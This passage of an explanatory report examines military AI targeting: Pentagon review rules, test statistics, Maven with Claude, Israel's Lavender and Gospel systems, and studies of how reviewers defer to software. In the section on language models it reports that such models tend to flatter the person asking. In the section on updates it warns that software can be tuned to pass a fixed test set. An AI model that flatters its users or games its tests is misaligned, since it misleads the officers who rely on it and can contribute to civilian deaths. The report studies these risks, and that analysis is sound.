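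The public learns much less. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes officials repeatedly declining to discuss which weapons had gone through the process. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published answers from officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. For three of the ten, officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so these answers do not show that anyone breached the directive. But the Pentagon has few people to help with such questions. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with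 department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that its responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

### The order for a new directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives few instructions about the content. The new version should ensure that the military adopts AI deliberately and respects the chain of command, and it should fit a broader policy of faster adoption, controllable systems and accountable commanders. The memorandum does not mention human judgement or specify whether to keep the senior review. It separately gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI.

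By early December there was no credible public report that the Pentagon had issued the new directive, so outsiders can't tell what it contains, if it exists. The Pentagon may have finished it quietly, as it did with its revised targeting doctrine in April. If so, the law requires it to brief Congress within 30 days of the change.

Other orders from Hegseth favour speed. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January memorandum in which he accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In September he signed another on weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov reports that it gives lawyers ten days to complete a review once they have the necessary information, and allows interim approvals where tests point to low or manageable risk. He issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone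 guidance*). Ten days may be plenty to review a gun that fires nets, but it is very little time to review software whose training data the lawyers would have to understand.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write the directive's review process into law, so that no secretary could abolish it alone. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the text the committee approved in June as part of the yearly defence bill. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end an attack and take manual control. The military would record the data and logic behind each target selection and keep a central store of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Investigators could use these records to find out why the software had scored the drilling rig as a launcher, and all the other brigades could learn from one brigade's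 near miss. The House committee's version mostly requires the Pentagon to consider these issues when it updates the directive.

Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that negotiators had not agreed on the bill by mid-November. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that people involved expected the final text to be released within days, but it was still not public on 4 December, so it was unclear whether the Senate's rules would become law.

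Under those rules, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. Yet the administration proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds for 2027. Congress had not settled Pentagon funding by mid-November either. If it adopts both the rules and the cut, the office will have to test more weapons with far less money.

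### What a clean test record proves

A tester shows a drone's software n civilian lorries, and it mistakes none of them for a launcher. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants to rule out every error rate that would make a clean record very unlikely, with a probability below 5 per cent. The boundary is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

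Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, and after 3,000 that it is below about 0.1 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests have not shown that. One error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 470 trials to show that the rate is below about 1 per cent with the same confidence.

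Whether an error rate of 0.1 per cent is good enough depends on how many lookalikes the weapon will encounter. The weapon in the earlier example, which searched 400 square kilometres for a day, encountered about 80. At that error rate, it would wrongly attack a lorry about once in 12 missions. To show that this happens less than once in 1,000 missions, the tester would need 240,000 trials without an error. No army will run that many trials with real lorries, so most would have to take place in simulation, which tests the software only on vehicles that somebody thought to include.

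Test trials can easily fail to be independent. Three thousand photographs of the same ten lorries, taken on one sunny afternoon, are closer to ten trials than to 3,000. Ten trials without an error rule out only error rates above 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The trials must also resemble the battlefield. For example, software might never mistake an ordinary truck for a launcher but make that mistake with 30 per cent of truck-mounted drilling rigs. On a test range without rigs, it passes 3,000 trials, and the tester reports an error rate below 0.1 per cent. The army then sends it to a dry region where one civilian truck in five is a rig, and it misidentifies 6 per cent of civilian trucks, 60 times the reported limit. The tester's calculation was correct, but the result applied only to places like the test range.

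Testing the software on trucks picked at random from the whole country might not reveal the fault. If one long truck in a thousand is a rig, 3,000 trials include about three rigs, and the software has roughly a one-in-three chance of getting all three right. Testers therefore need to identify the objects that are easy to confuse with a target and test several hundred of each, although this works only for the objects they think of.

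An enemy will also change the battlefield on purpose. If an army learns that the drones spare drilling rigs, it may hide its launchers under derricks. The directive requires tests against "adaptive adversaries", and a team of soldiers can play the enemy. But if the system makes no mistakes in these tests, that result applies only to the tricks the team tried.

### Updates after the review

Engineers who discover the problem with rigs will want to retrain the software, and the army should want them to. But the retrained version may recognise rigs and start misidentifying buses. The 3,000 trials of the old version don't support any limit on the new version's error rate.

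Under the directive, a modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. After smaller changes, testers check that critical safety features still work. The directive does not define "substantially", and the amount of new code is a poor guide to how much the weapon's behaviour has changed. Retraining on 500 extra pictures, for example, can change the behaviour without changing any code.

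Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum bars the armed services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. This sensibly stops the Navy from redoing the Army's work, but it has a similar difficulty, because sometimes only a test can reveal that a change has created a new risk.

A full review of every version would be impractical and could lead to deaths. A team that releases an update every two weeks would need 78,000 clean trials a year to keep supporting a limit of 0.1 per cent. Soldiers would also have to keep using the version that does not recognise rigs while officials reviewed the one that does. It would be better to rerun all the recorded trials automatically on each new version and return it for review if it does worse on any kind of object. Testers would have to keep adding cases that the engineers have never seen, because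 software tuned to a fixed set of trials can end up doing well only on that set.

AI tools now generate some software changes. A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must also record which models and datasets they used to write or test the software.

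### Targeting software as a weapon

The program that put the drilling rig on the officer's screen could have avoided senior review. The directive applies only to weapon systems, and a program that recommends targets to a person does not fire anything. The missile probably passed its own review years earlier, before anyone could know what software would help choose its targets. Article 36 may apply more broadly, because it also covers new means and methods of warfare, but lawyers disagree about whether that includes a program that only advises.

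*Defining Autonomy*, by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that targeting software should count as a weapon. The directive already defines autonomy by what a person still has to do, not by what the weapon is made of. If a program chooses a target and sends a drone to hit it, officials who review only the drone miss the part that makes the choice. The researchers would therefore define an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is built into a munition or is the software that commands one. They also want the military to experiment with autonomy now, because Russia is already learning from its use in Ukraine.

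Their definition would still leave out the program in the drilling-rig case, because an officer had to approve the strike. Elsewhere they go much further and would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to killing or destruction. That would include the program, but arguably also software that merges radar tracks or plans fuel deliveries.

This breadth is the best argument against the proposal. Three senior officials cannot study hundreds of frequently updated programs, and would soon be approving them without proper review. Calling the software a "weapon that selects targets" might also weaken the officer's sense of responsibility, since someone who receives a list from it may feel that the targets have already been selected. And the existing definition arguably covers software that selects and attacks targets without a person, as part of the weapon system. Just Security favours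 a smaller change. The Pentagon would keep its definitions but clarify how they apply to AI agents that plan operations and how tightly an operator must define a group of targets.

The Pentagon could close most of the gap without classifying the software as a weapon. It could require a legal review and published test standards for any program that nominates targets, and reserve senior approval for systems that attack by themselves. Testers would have to measure the program together with the officers who use it, at wartime speed, because the program's mistakes lead to deaths only when officers fail to catch them. Testers would also need to know what information the program uses to nominate a target and what its score means.

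## How software proposes targets

Before a target appears on an officer's screen, people have decided which sensors feed the program, which objects it should recognise and what confidence level it must reach before marking one. The best-documented program of this kind is Palantir's Maven Smart System. The fullest public account, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), draws on military demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson.

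### One truck through Maven

Suppose staff are using Maven to look for missile launchers in the valley where the drilling crew works. The system first combines drone video, satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and written reports into a single map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources in 2024, and CSIS reports that the number has grown significantly since. Drew Cukor, the retired marine colonel who first led the project, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. People decide in advance which sources may feed the map. If nobody connects the local register of drilling permits, the map will not show that a crew has permission to drill there.

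Computer-vision models then search the video frames and draw a yellow box around each object that resembles something in their training data. Whoever prepared that data chose the labels and the examples of each. A model with only the labels "launcher" and "lorry" must give a drilling rig one of those labels or leave it unmarked. People also set the confidence score required before a model draws a box. Models do worse in places that look different from their training pictures. The podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses the first weeks of the war in Ukraine, when the American models were not adapted to snow or tanks and staff had them retrained overnight. Analysts can accept or correct each label the models assign.

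Before an object detected on a video frame becomes a target, staff need to know whether their records already list it as a military site or as a place nobody may strike. The matching step takes the detection and its location, and either links them to an existing file or creates a new entry. CSIS lists "target management" among Maven's basic functions but gives no details of this matching. The result depends on who entered each record, on what evidence, and how often anyone has to recheck it, which may all have been decided years earlier. If an old file lists the drilling company's yard as a barracks, the match will make the rig look more like a launcher, although the file is only evidence of what stood there before. An outdated record of this kind appears to have contributed to the American strike on a school at Minab in Iran.

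Next, the software ranks the candidates. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can ask for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, in order of strategic importance. Somebody has to decide what counts as important. If launchers come first because they threaten American bases, the rig misidentified as a launcher ranks above a correctly identified fuel depot. Its rank reflects how much a real launcher would matter, not how likely the rig is to be one. An officer who sees only the rank could easily confuse the two.

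The system then proposes a weapon. In public demonstrations it compares the available aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and users can choose between them. Maven can also show where civilians are, but CSIS does not say whether this affects how it ranks weapons. If it doesn't, the first suggestion may be an aircraft that can arrive quickly with a bomb large enough to destroy the neighbouring houses, even if a drone with a smaller missile could arrive ten minutes later.

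Finally, Maven drafts the strike package, the plan for the attack. Given the target and the chosen unit, it proposes a direction of attack and munitions, within limits that people have set on what each unit may do. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. Removing those transfers saves time and prevents copying errors. But each transfer also put the target in front of another person, who might have questioned the identification if, for example, a supposed launcher had a derrick.

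According to an assessment of army exercises in 2023 and 2024, quoted by CSIS, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is a large gain in output, but it was measured in exercises, where wrong targets don't lead to deaths. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but it gives no rate of wrong nominations before or after Maven to support this.

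### What language models add

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, and Claude has since powered Maven's language functions. Users can question the system in ordinary English, have it analyse documents they upload and build small tools without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that language models can also search thousands of detections from the vision models for patterns over time. An analyst might ask which long vehicles in a valley have moved only at night this month. An unnamed official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from computer vision.

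Reports differ on whether Claude itself proposes targets. In March 2026 Manson said that the language models "aren't finding the targets through computer vision" but speed up the processes around a decision (Bateman and Manson, machine-made transcript). Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet citing The Washington Post, reports that Maven with Claude suggested targets, ranked them and issued precise coordinates. Klare also reports that the combined system can generate target lists.

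Part of the disagreement is over what counts as finding a target. If a vision model marks 4,000 vehicles in images and a language model picks out 30 that behave like launchers, the language model has proposed 30 targets without detecting anything in an image itself. The Post also describes Maven and Claude together, so its account does not establish which of them produced the coordinates. It remains unclear whether officers worked through lists that Claude had selected or Claude only sorted and summarised what other software and people had chosen.

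Anyone checking for mistakes needs to know which kind of model proposed a target, because vision models and language models go wrong in different ways. A vision model can mistake a rig for a launcher because the two look alike. A language model can misread the date of a report or invent a detail, and Manson notes that such models tend to agree with the person asking. An analyst who asks which of these trucks are launchers has already suggested that some are. A fluent paragraph with three reasons may persuade an officer more than a confidence score of 0.94 would, even if all three reasons rest on the same mistaken label.

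### The pace of strikes in Iran

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Pentagon officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. By late March the total had reached 7,800. On 8 April the White House counted more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defence targets.

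These totals do not show how many of the targets were proposed by software. Armies list fixed sites such as radar stations long before a war, and Maven may have done little more for those than help choose an aircraft. Other targets may have been moving or newly discovered, as Manson pointed out. The totals also do not show how many of the targets hit were the right ones. The White House called all of them legitimate military targets, while news organisations reported the destruction of civilian facilities. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

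Officials also say that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, reading them all would take 25,000 people working eight hours a day. Probably no one reads most of these pages, so analysts depend on the software's selection of what to show them and what to leave out. Harper (2026) reported in September, in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, that more than 100,000 personnel now use Maven, up from a reported 20,000 in May 2025. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools can cut processes from hours or days to seconds, but that humans would always make the final decisions, according to RTÉ.

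### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

Public descriptions of Maven mostly concern vehicles and buildings. In Gaza, the Israeli army reportedly used software to mark individual people as well. The main accounts come from +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication Local Call, which interviewed intelligence officers on condition of anonymity.

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, describes Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), an Israeli army system that recommends buildings to bomb, including the homes of suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said the system produced 100 new targets a day in 2021, while staff had once produced 50 a year in Gaza. The army hit 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day, compared with at most about 120 a day in the 2014 war. One officer said his unit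 felt judged by how many targets it generated. Each target's file included the number of civilians the attack would probably kill. A general directive such as "Collateral Damage 5" authorised attacks on every target with a figure of five or fewer.

According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the Lavender software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Four officers said that it marked about 37,000 people, which one officer described as its peak. A book by the commander of the army's Unit 8200 calls people a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. It describes a similar machine and lists features that might raise a person's score, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

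About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had selected by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the voice on the phone was a man's, a check that could identify women marked by mistake but not men.

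If 10 per cent of 37,000 were wrong, Lavender marked 3,700 people in error. The true number may have been higher, because the test measured affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza, and a police officer could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. One source who worked with Lavender's developers said that the training data included civil defence workers, which made the system more likely to mark other civilians with similar patterns of communication. Another officer said that Lavender sometimes marked a man whose relative had given him a phone. If 90 per cent of 37,000 were correct, Lavender had identified 33,300 militants, more than the roughly 30,000 members Israel thought Hamas had. Islamic Jihad members may account for the difference, or errors may have been more common at the peak than in the test.

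Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked people on the list and alerted officers when they entered their family homes, where the army bombed them, often at night. One source added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Two sources said that in the early weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and that on several occasions it authorised more than 100 for a senior commander. An American general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State said the allowance for a low-level commander in that campaign was typically zero. A fixed allowance is hard to reconcile with proportionality, which requires weighing each attack. It is hardest to justify when the software is wrong, because the deaths then bring no military advantage.

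The officers disagree about how long the mass attacks on junior militants lasted. One said they stopped after the first week or two, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the army approved automatic use of the lists only after two weeks. An officer spoke of thousands of people killed in such attacks, but the number of people marked as targets does not show how many were bombed.

### The army's denial and later evidence

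In a 2024 reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026 (IDF, 2024), it added that neither Lavender nor Gospel can be the sole basis for a target. It said an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised officer must approve the result, and a commander must assess each strike individually.

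Much of this reply describes rules, which do not refute the officers' account of what they did. An army can require independent examination and still have staff who spend 20 seconds on it under pressure. The two sides do contradict each other on whether the army had software that rated people, and Human Rights Watch (2024) found evidence against the army on this point. In a February 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that rates people by their suspected links to militants. It may have been Lavender or a related tool, but the army had denied using any system of this kind.

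The method in that presentation, positive-unlabelled learning, trains software on a group of suspected militants and a much larger group of people whose status nobody has established. The software therefore has few confirmed civilians to learn from, which also makes it hard to measure how often it marks a civilian as a militant. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army had a tool that worked like Where's Daddy?, and warned that a phone's location is not accurate enough to prove where its owner is. Phones also change hands often in a war, so the person carrying one may not be its owner.

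Ynet, summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that by October 2023 engineers and technologists made up 60 per cent of Unit 8200, twice the share of a decade earlier. It also reports that they displaced Arabic-language experts and that the unit dismissed officers who criticised the use of AI. If so, the unit lost some of the people best able to notice when two men with the same nickname had been confused. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the army used these tools more for speed than for accuracy, but cautions that outsiders cannot fully check the reports without access to the systems.

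### Thirty thousand fighters among a million people

A classifier with a low error rate can still put many civilians on a target list. In an invented example, a region has 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 are fighters. The classifier correctly marks 90 per cent of the fighters, or 27,000 people, and wrongly marks 1 per cent of the other 970,000, or 9,700. The list then has 36,700 names, and 26 per cent of them are not fighters. The maker could still truthfully advertise 98.7 per cent accuracy, because the classifier is right about that share of the whole population.

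The list contains so many civilians because most people in the region are civilians. If only 3,000 of the million people were fighters, the same classifier would mark 12,670 people, of whom 79 per cent would not be fighters. The same software can therefore work tolerably in a militant stronghold but badly in a quiet town.

Officers can also change the threshold, the score above which the software marks someone. The table returns to the region with 30,000 fighters.

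| Threshold | Fighters caught | Others wrongly marked | Names on the list | Share who are not fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70%, or 21,000 | 0.1%, or 970 | 21,970 | 4% |
| Middle | 90%, or 27,000 | 1%, or 9,700 | 36,700 | 26% |
| Loose | 95%, or 28,500 | 3%, or 29,100 | 57,600 | 51% |

Moving from the middle setting to the loose one adds 1,500 fighters to the list and 19,400 people who are not fighters, about 13 for each fighter. Because the software has classed these non-fighters as targets, the estimate of civilian harm would leave them out and include only the people around them.

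### Who sets the threshold

If officers attack the people on the list with little further checking, whoever moves the threshold from middle to loose makes a larger decision about lethal force than most officers do when they approve a single strike. It may not feel like a decision about lethal force, because the person only changes a number and sees no names. The law presumes that people are civilians, but that presumption has little effect when half the names on the list belong to civilians.

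The head of AI at Israel's Unit 8200 said, "we rank the results and determine the threshold". Human Rights Watch also reports that military officers set the threshold. An officer told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets, they attacked at a lower threshold because superiors were shouting at them for more. At that threshold, the software marked police and civil defence workers. The test that found 90 per cent accuracy does not show how accurate those lists were unless somebody repeated it at the lower threshold.

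The same officer defended the software with an argument much like Arkin's, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right about the soldier, but his own account shows how anger and pressure can still affect targeting. If an angry superior demands a longer list, the threshold can be lowered, and the software will then mark more civilians.

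A commander with the authority to approve the resulting strikes should choose the threshold at which the software proposes a target. Engineers should present the options as numbers of people, not as a score between 0 and 1. They would have to estimate those numbers by checking a sample of names at each threshold, and again when the software moves to a new region. The commander should sign for the chosen threshold, and should have to sign again before anyone loosens it because the software is proposing few targets.

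A looser threshold can be acceptable if analysts use the list only to decide whom to investigate. At an hour per name, 100 analysts working 12 hours a day would need 48 days to examine the 57,600 people listed under the looser threshold. At 20 seconds per name, they would need just over three hours.

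## Checking a target that software has proposed

The record of an officer's approval can contain the same name, time and decision whether the officer studied the target for an hour or glanced at it for 20 seconds. At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon or a company that builds targeting software.

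The commission opened with a story about Nick Ellison, an American squad leader on patrol in Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. Two young men in a car began firing a machine gun. Ellison made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered the squad to hold fire. The men were brothers of a bridegroom, celebrating his wedding.

Ellison had a moment to look, evidence he had seen himself, the experience to interpret it and the authority to hold fire. A reviewer who checks a target proposed by software needs the same four things.

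### What a reviewer needs

The time a review takes depends on what the reviewer has to do. Opening a second image of the drilling rig takes seconds, but finding out who owns the rig may take half an hour. Mysyshyn told the hearing that AI had already cut the time decisions took in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and doubted that one person supervising several systems could spot a bad recommendation before it did harm.

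The reviewer also needs information from outside the software, not just a cropped image and a score. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related problem, the "triage trap", in which the software removes the alternatives before the commander looks. For example, an officer can't choose to wait until a truck reaches an empty road if the screen offers only three ways to bomb it now. In ordinary automation bias, by contrast, the commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the software recommends.

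People who check targets need enough skill to recognise the software's mistakes. In early tests of Maven, human analysts identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time and the software 60 per cent, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). In snow, the software was correct 30 per cent of the time. Analysts that good could catch many of the software's errors, although they would still get about one tank in six wrong. They may also lose the skill if they spend years confirming the software's labels instead of assigning their own. A bill by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects its personnel's skills.

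Checking a proposed target involves more than confirming what it is. According to War on the Rocks, British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether the force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser consider whether it should. An enemy commander, for example, may be a lawful target but also be secretly negotiating a ceasefire, so even perfect identification by software would not settle whether to attack.

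Finally, a reviewer must be able to refuse a target without being punished. Officers may formally have this right but know that headquarters will call if they refuse three targets in a shift, but not if they approve three. The Israeli officer whose superiors shouted for more targets was in roughly this position.

### Half an hour or twenty seconds

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets in a day and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch 30 per cent of the errors would let through 70 wrong strikes, compared with 10 for reviewers who catch 90 per cent. At 20 seconds a target, one person can finish the list in under six hours. At 30 minutes a target, the work takes 500 hours, so finishing it in a day requires 42 people working 12-hour shifts.

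The slow reviews take about 494 more hours than the quick ones. If the quick reviews caught 30 per cent of errors and the slow ones 90 per cent, which are invented rates, the slow reviews would prevent 60 more wrong strikes. That is roughly eight hours of one analyst's work for each strike prevented. If the slow reviews prevented only 20 more, the figure would still be only about 25 hours.

War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, the pace widely cited for the war in Iran, leaves about 86 seconds for each decision, but this is true only if one desk handles them all. An army chooses how many reviewers to employ, and one that saves as many staff with Maven as the exercises of 2023 and 2024 suggested would have enough people for 42, if it can train them. It can't divide every step among them, though, and a single commander who must approve all 1,000 strikes would still have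 about 86 seconds for each.

### Experiments with civilians

More time helps only if people use it to question the software. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people give up their own judgement when a robot disagrees. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed, and they then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times, after a reminder that errors could kill children. The robot had said it could be wrong, but nobody told the participants that its advice was random.

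In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so 67.3 per cent of the time. In the laboratory, 72.1 per cent of first answers were right, but only 53.8 per cent of final answers were right when the robot had disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance. A robot that only displayed its verdict in a text box was nearly as persuasive as one with a face and gestures.

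The symbol had disappeared, so these participants could not check it again, and their average confidence in their first answers was about 55 out of 100. Deferring to a partner that seemed competent was not foolish, and they had no way to learn that it was guessing. Their position was therefore closer to that of the officer with a cropped image and a score than to that of one who can open a second picture. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble military procedures and that researchers should repeat the work with trained people.

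In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to look at the aircraft. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which they could check against their own judgement, and were told that the adviser was either thoroughly tested or still in testing. They could then change their answer.

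People switched their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. A short course on AI might therefore make some officers more deferential, though the survey compared different people rather than following anyone through a course. People also switched more often when the image was harder. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, some switches were improvements, so these figures measure how much the advice influenced people rather than how often it misled them.

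### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used the same task to compare the errors of 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with those of 702 young people from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent, counting the trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent.

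Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Military education may explain these differences, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, by which time more people had used AI.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and treats this as aversion to algorithms. The figure is probably much too high, because the number of trials suggests that it includes rounds in which the AI confirmed a correct first answer and the participant kept it, which is not a rejection of advice.

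In a much larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Israeli military personnel were reluctant to follow targeting software, especially when a strike would harm many civilians. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 participants. In an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), one of the researchers reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, and complains that people often claim automation bias in targeting without evidence. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explaining the software's advice reduced participants' reluctance and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

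This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically accept what the software proposes, but it does not show that they catch its mistakes. A reviewer who distrusts the software and rejects a fifth of its proposals at random would stop 20 of the 100 wrong strikes, along with 180 of the 900 right ones.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the accounts of Israeli officers who told +972 Magazine that they adopted Lavender's lists with hardly any checking. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. If the officers' accounts are right, the army's permission to adopt the lists and the demand for targets could explain why the officers did not act on any distrust they felt. In both versions, the officers' superiors made the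 important decisions, which an experiment with individual volunteers would not detect.

A human adviser can be just as persuasive as a machine. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command simulation. The cadets then chose how many soldiers or civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice (49 per cent of those with the robot and 48 per cent of those with the human). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their choice only because the researchers asked the question a second time.

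### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

None of these experiments measured how many wrong targets trained officers catch during a war. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed serving officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, but asked what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions.

The most useful comparison for experts who can see the evidence themselves comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Experience helped considerably,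 but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong with the mammogram in front of them.

Fatigue may make people worse at checking proposed targets in war. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, people searching for undersea threats became more confident in their false alarms when tired. Automatic cues did not improve their detection when they were alert, but their performance with the cues stayed steady as they tired.

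On the other hand, a real targeting cell has lawyers, several sensors and sometimes hours to work with, and its members know that people will die if they are wrong. The experiments suggest only that even experts can be badly misled. How badly depends on training, evidence and orders, so an army that wants to know how often its own reviewers catch mistaken proposals has to measure it.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

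Armies often respond to the risk of error by requiring another reviewer to approve the target. If two reviewers each independently catch 30 per cent of errors, the first reduces 100 wrong nominations to 70, and the second reduces those to 49.

But reviewers who see the same screen tend to miss the same errors. Suppose that 60 of the 100 wrong nominations cannot be detected from the screen, because a record is out of date, as apparently happened at Minab, or because the crop cuts off the drill. The screen shows some clue to the other 40, and each reviewer spots three quarters of those that remain. The first reviewer catches 30 and leaves 70 errors in total. The second catches seven or eight of the ten remaining errors that have a clue, which leaves 62 or 63. Even a hundred reviewers could not get below 60. A single reviewer who had a separate source with clues to all 100 errors, and spotted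 three quarters of them, would leave only 25.

Separate evidence may not be enough if both reviewers learned the job from the same software. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors when they later worked without it.

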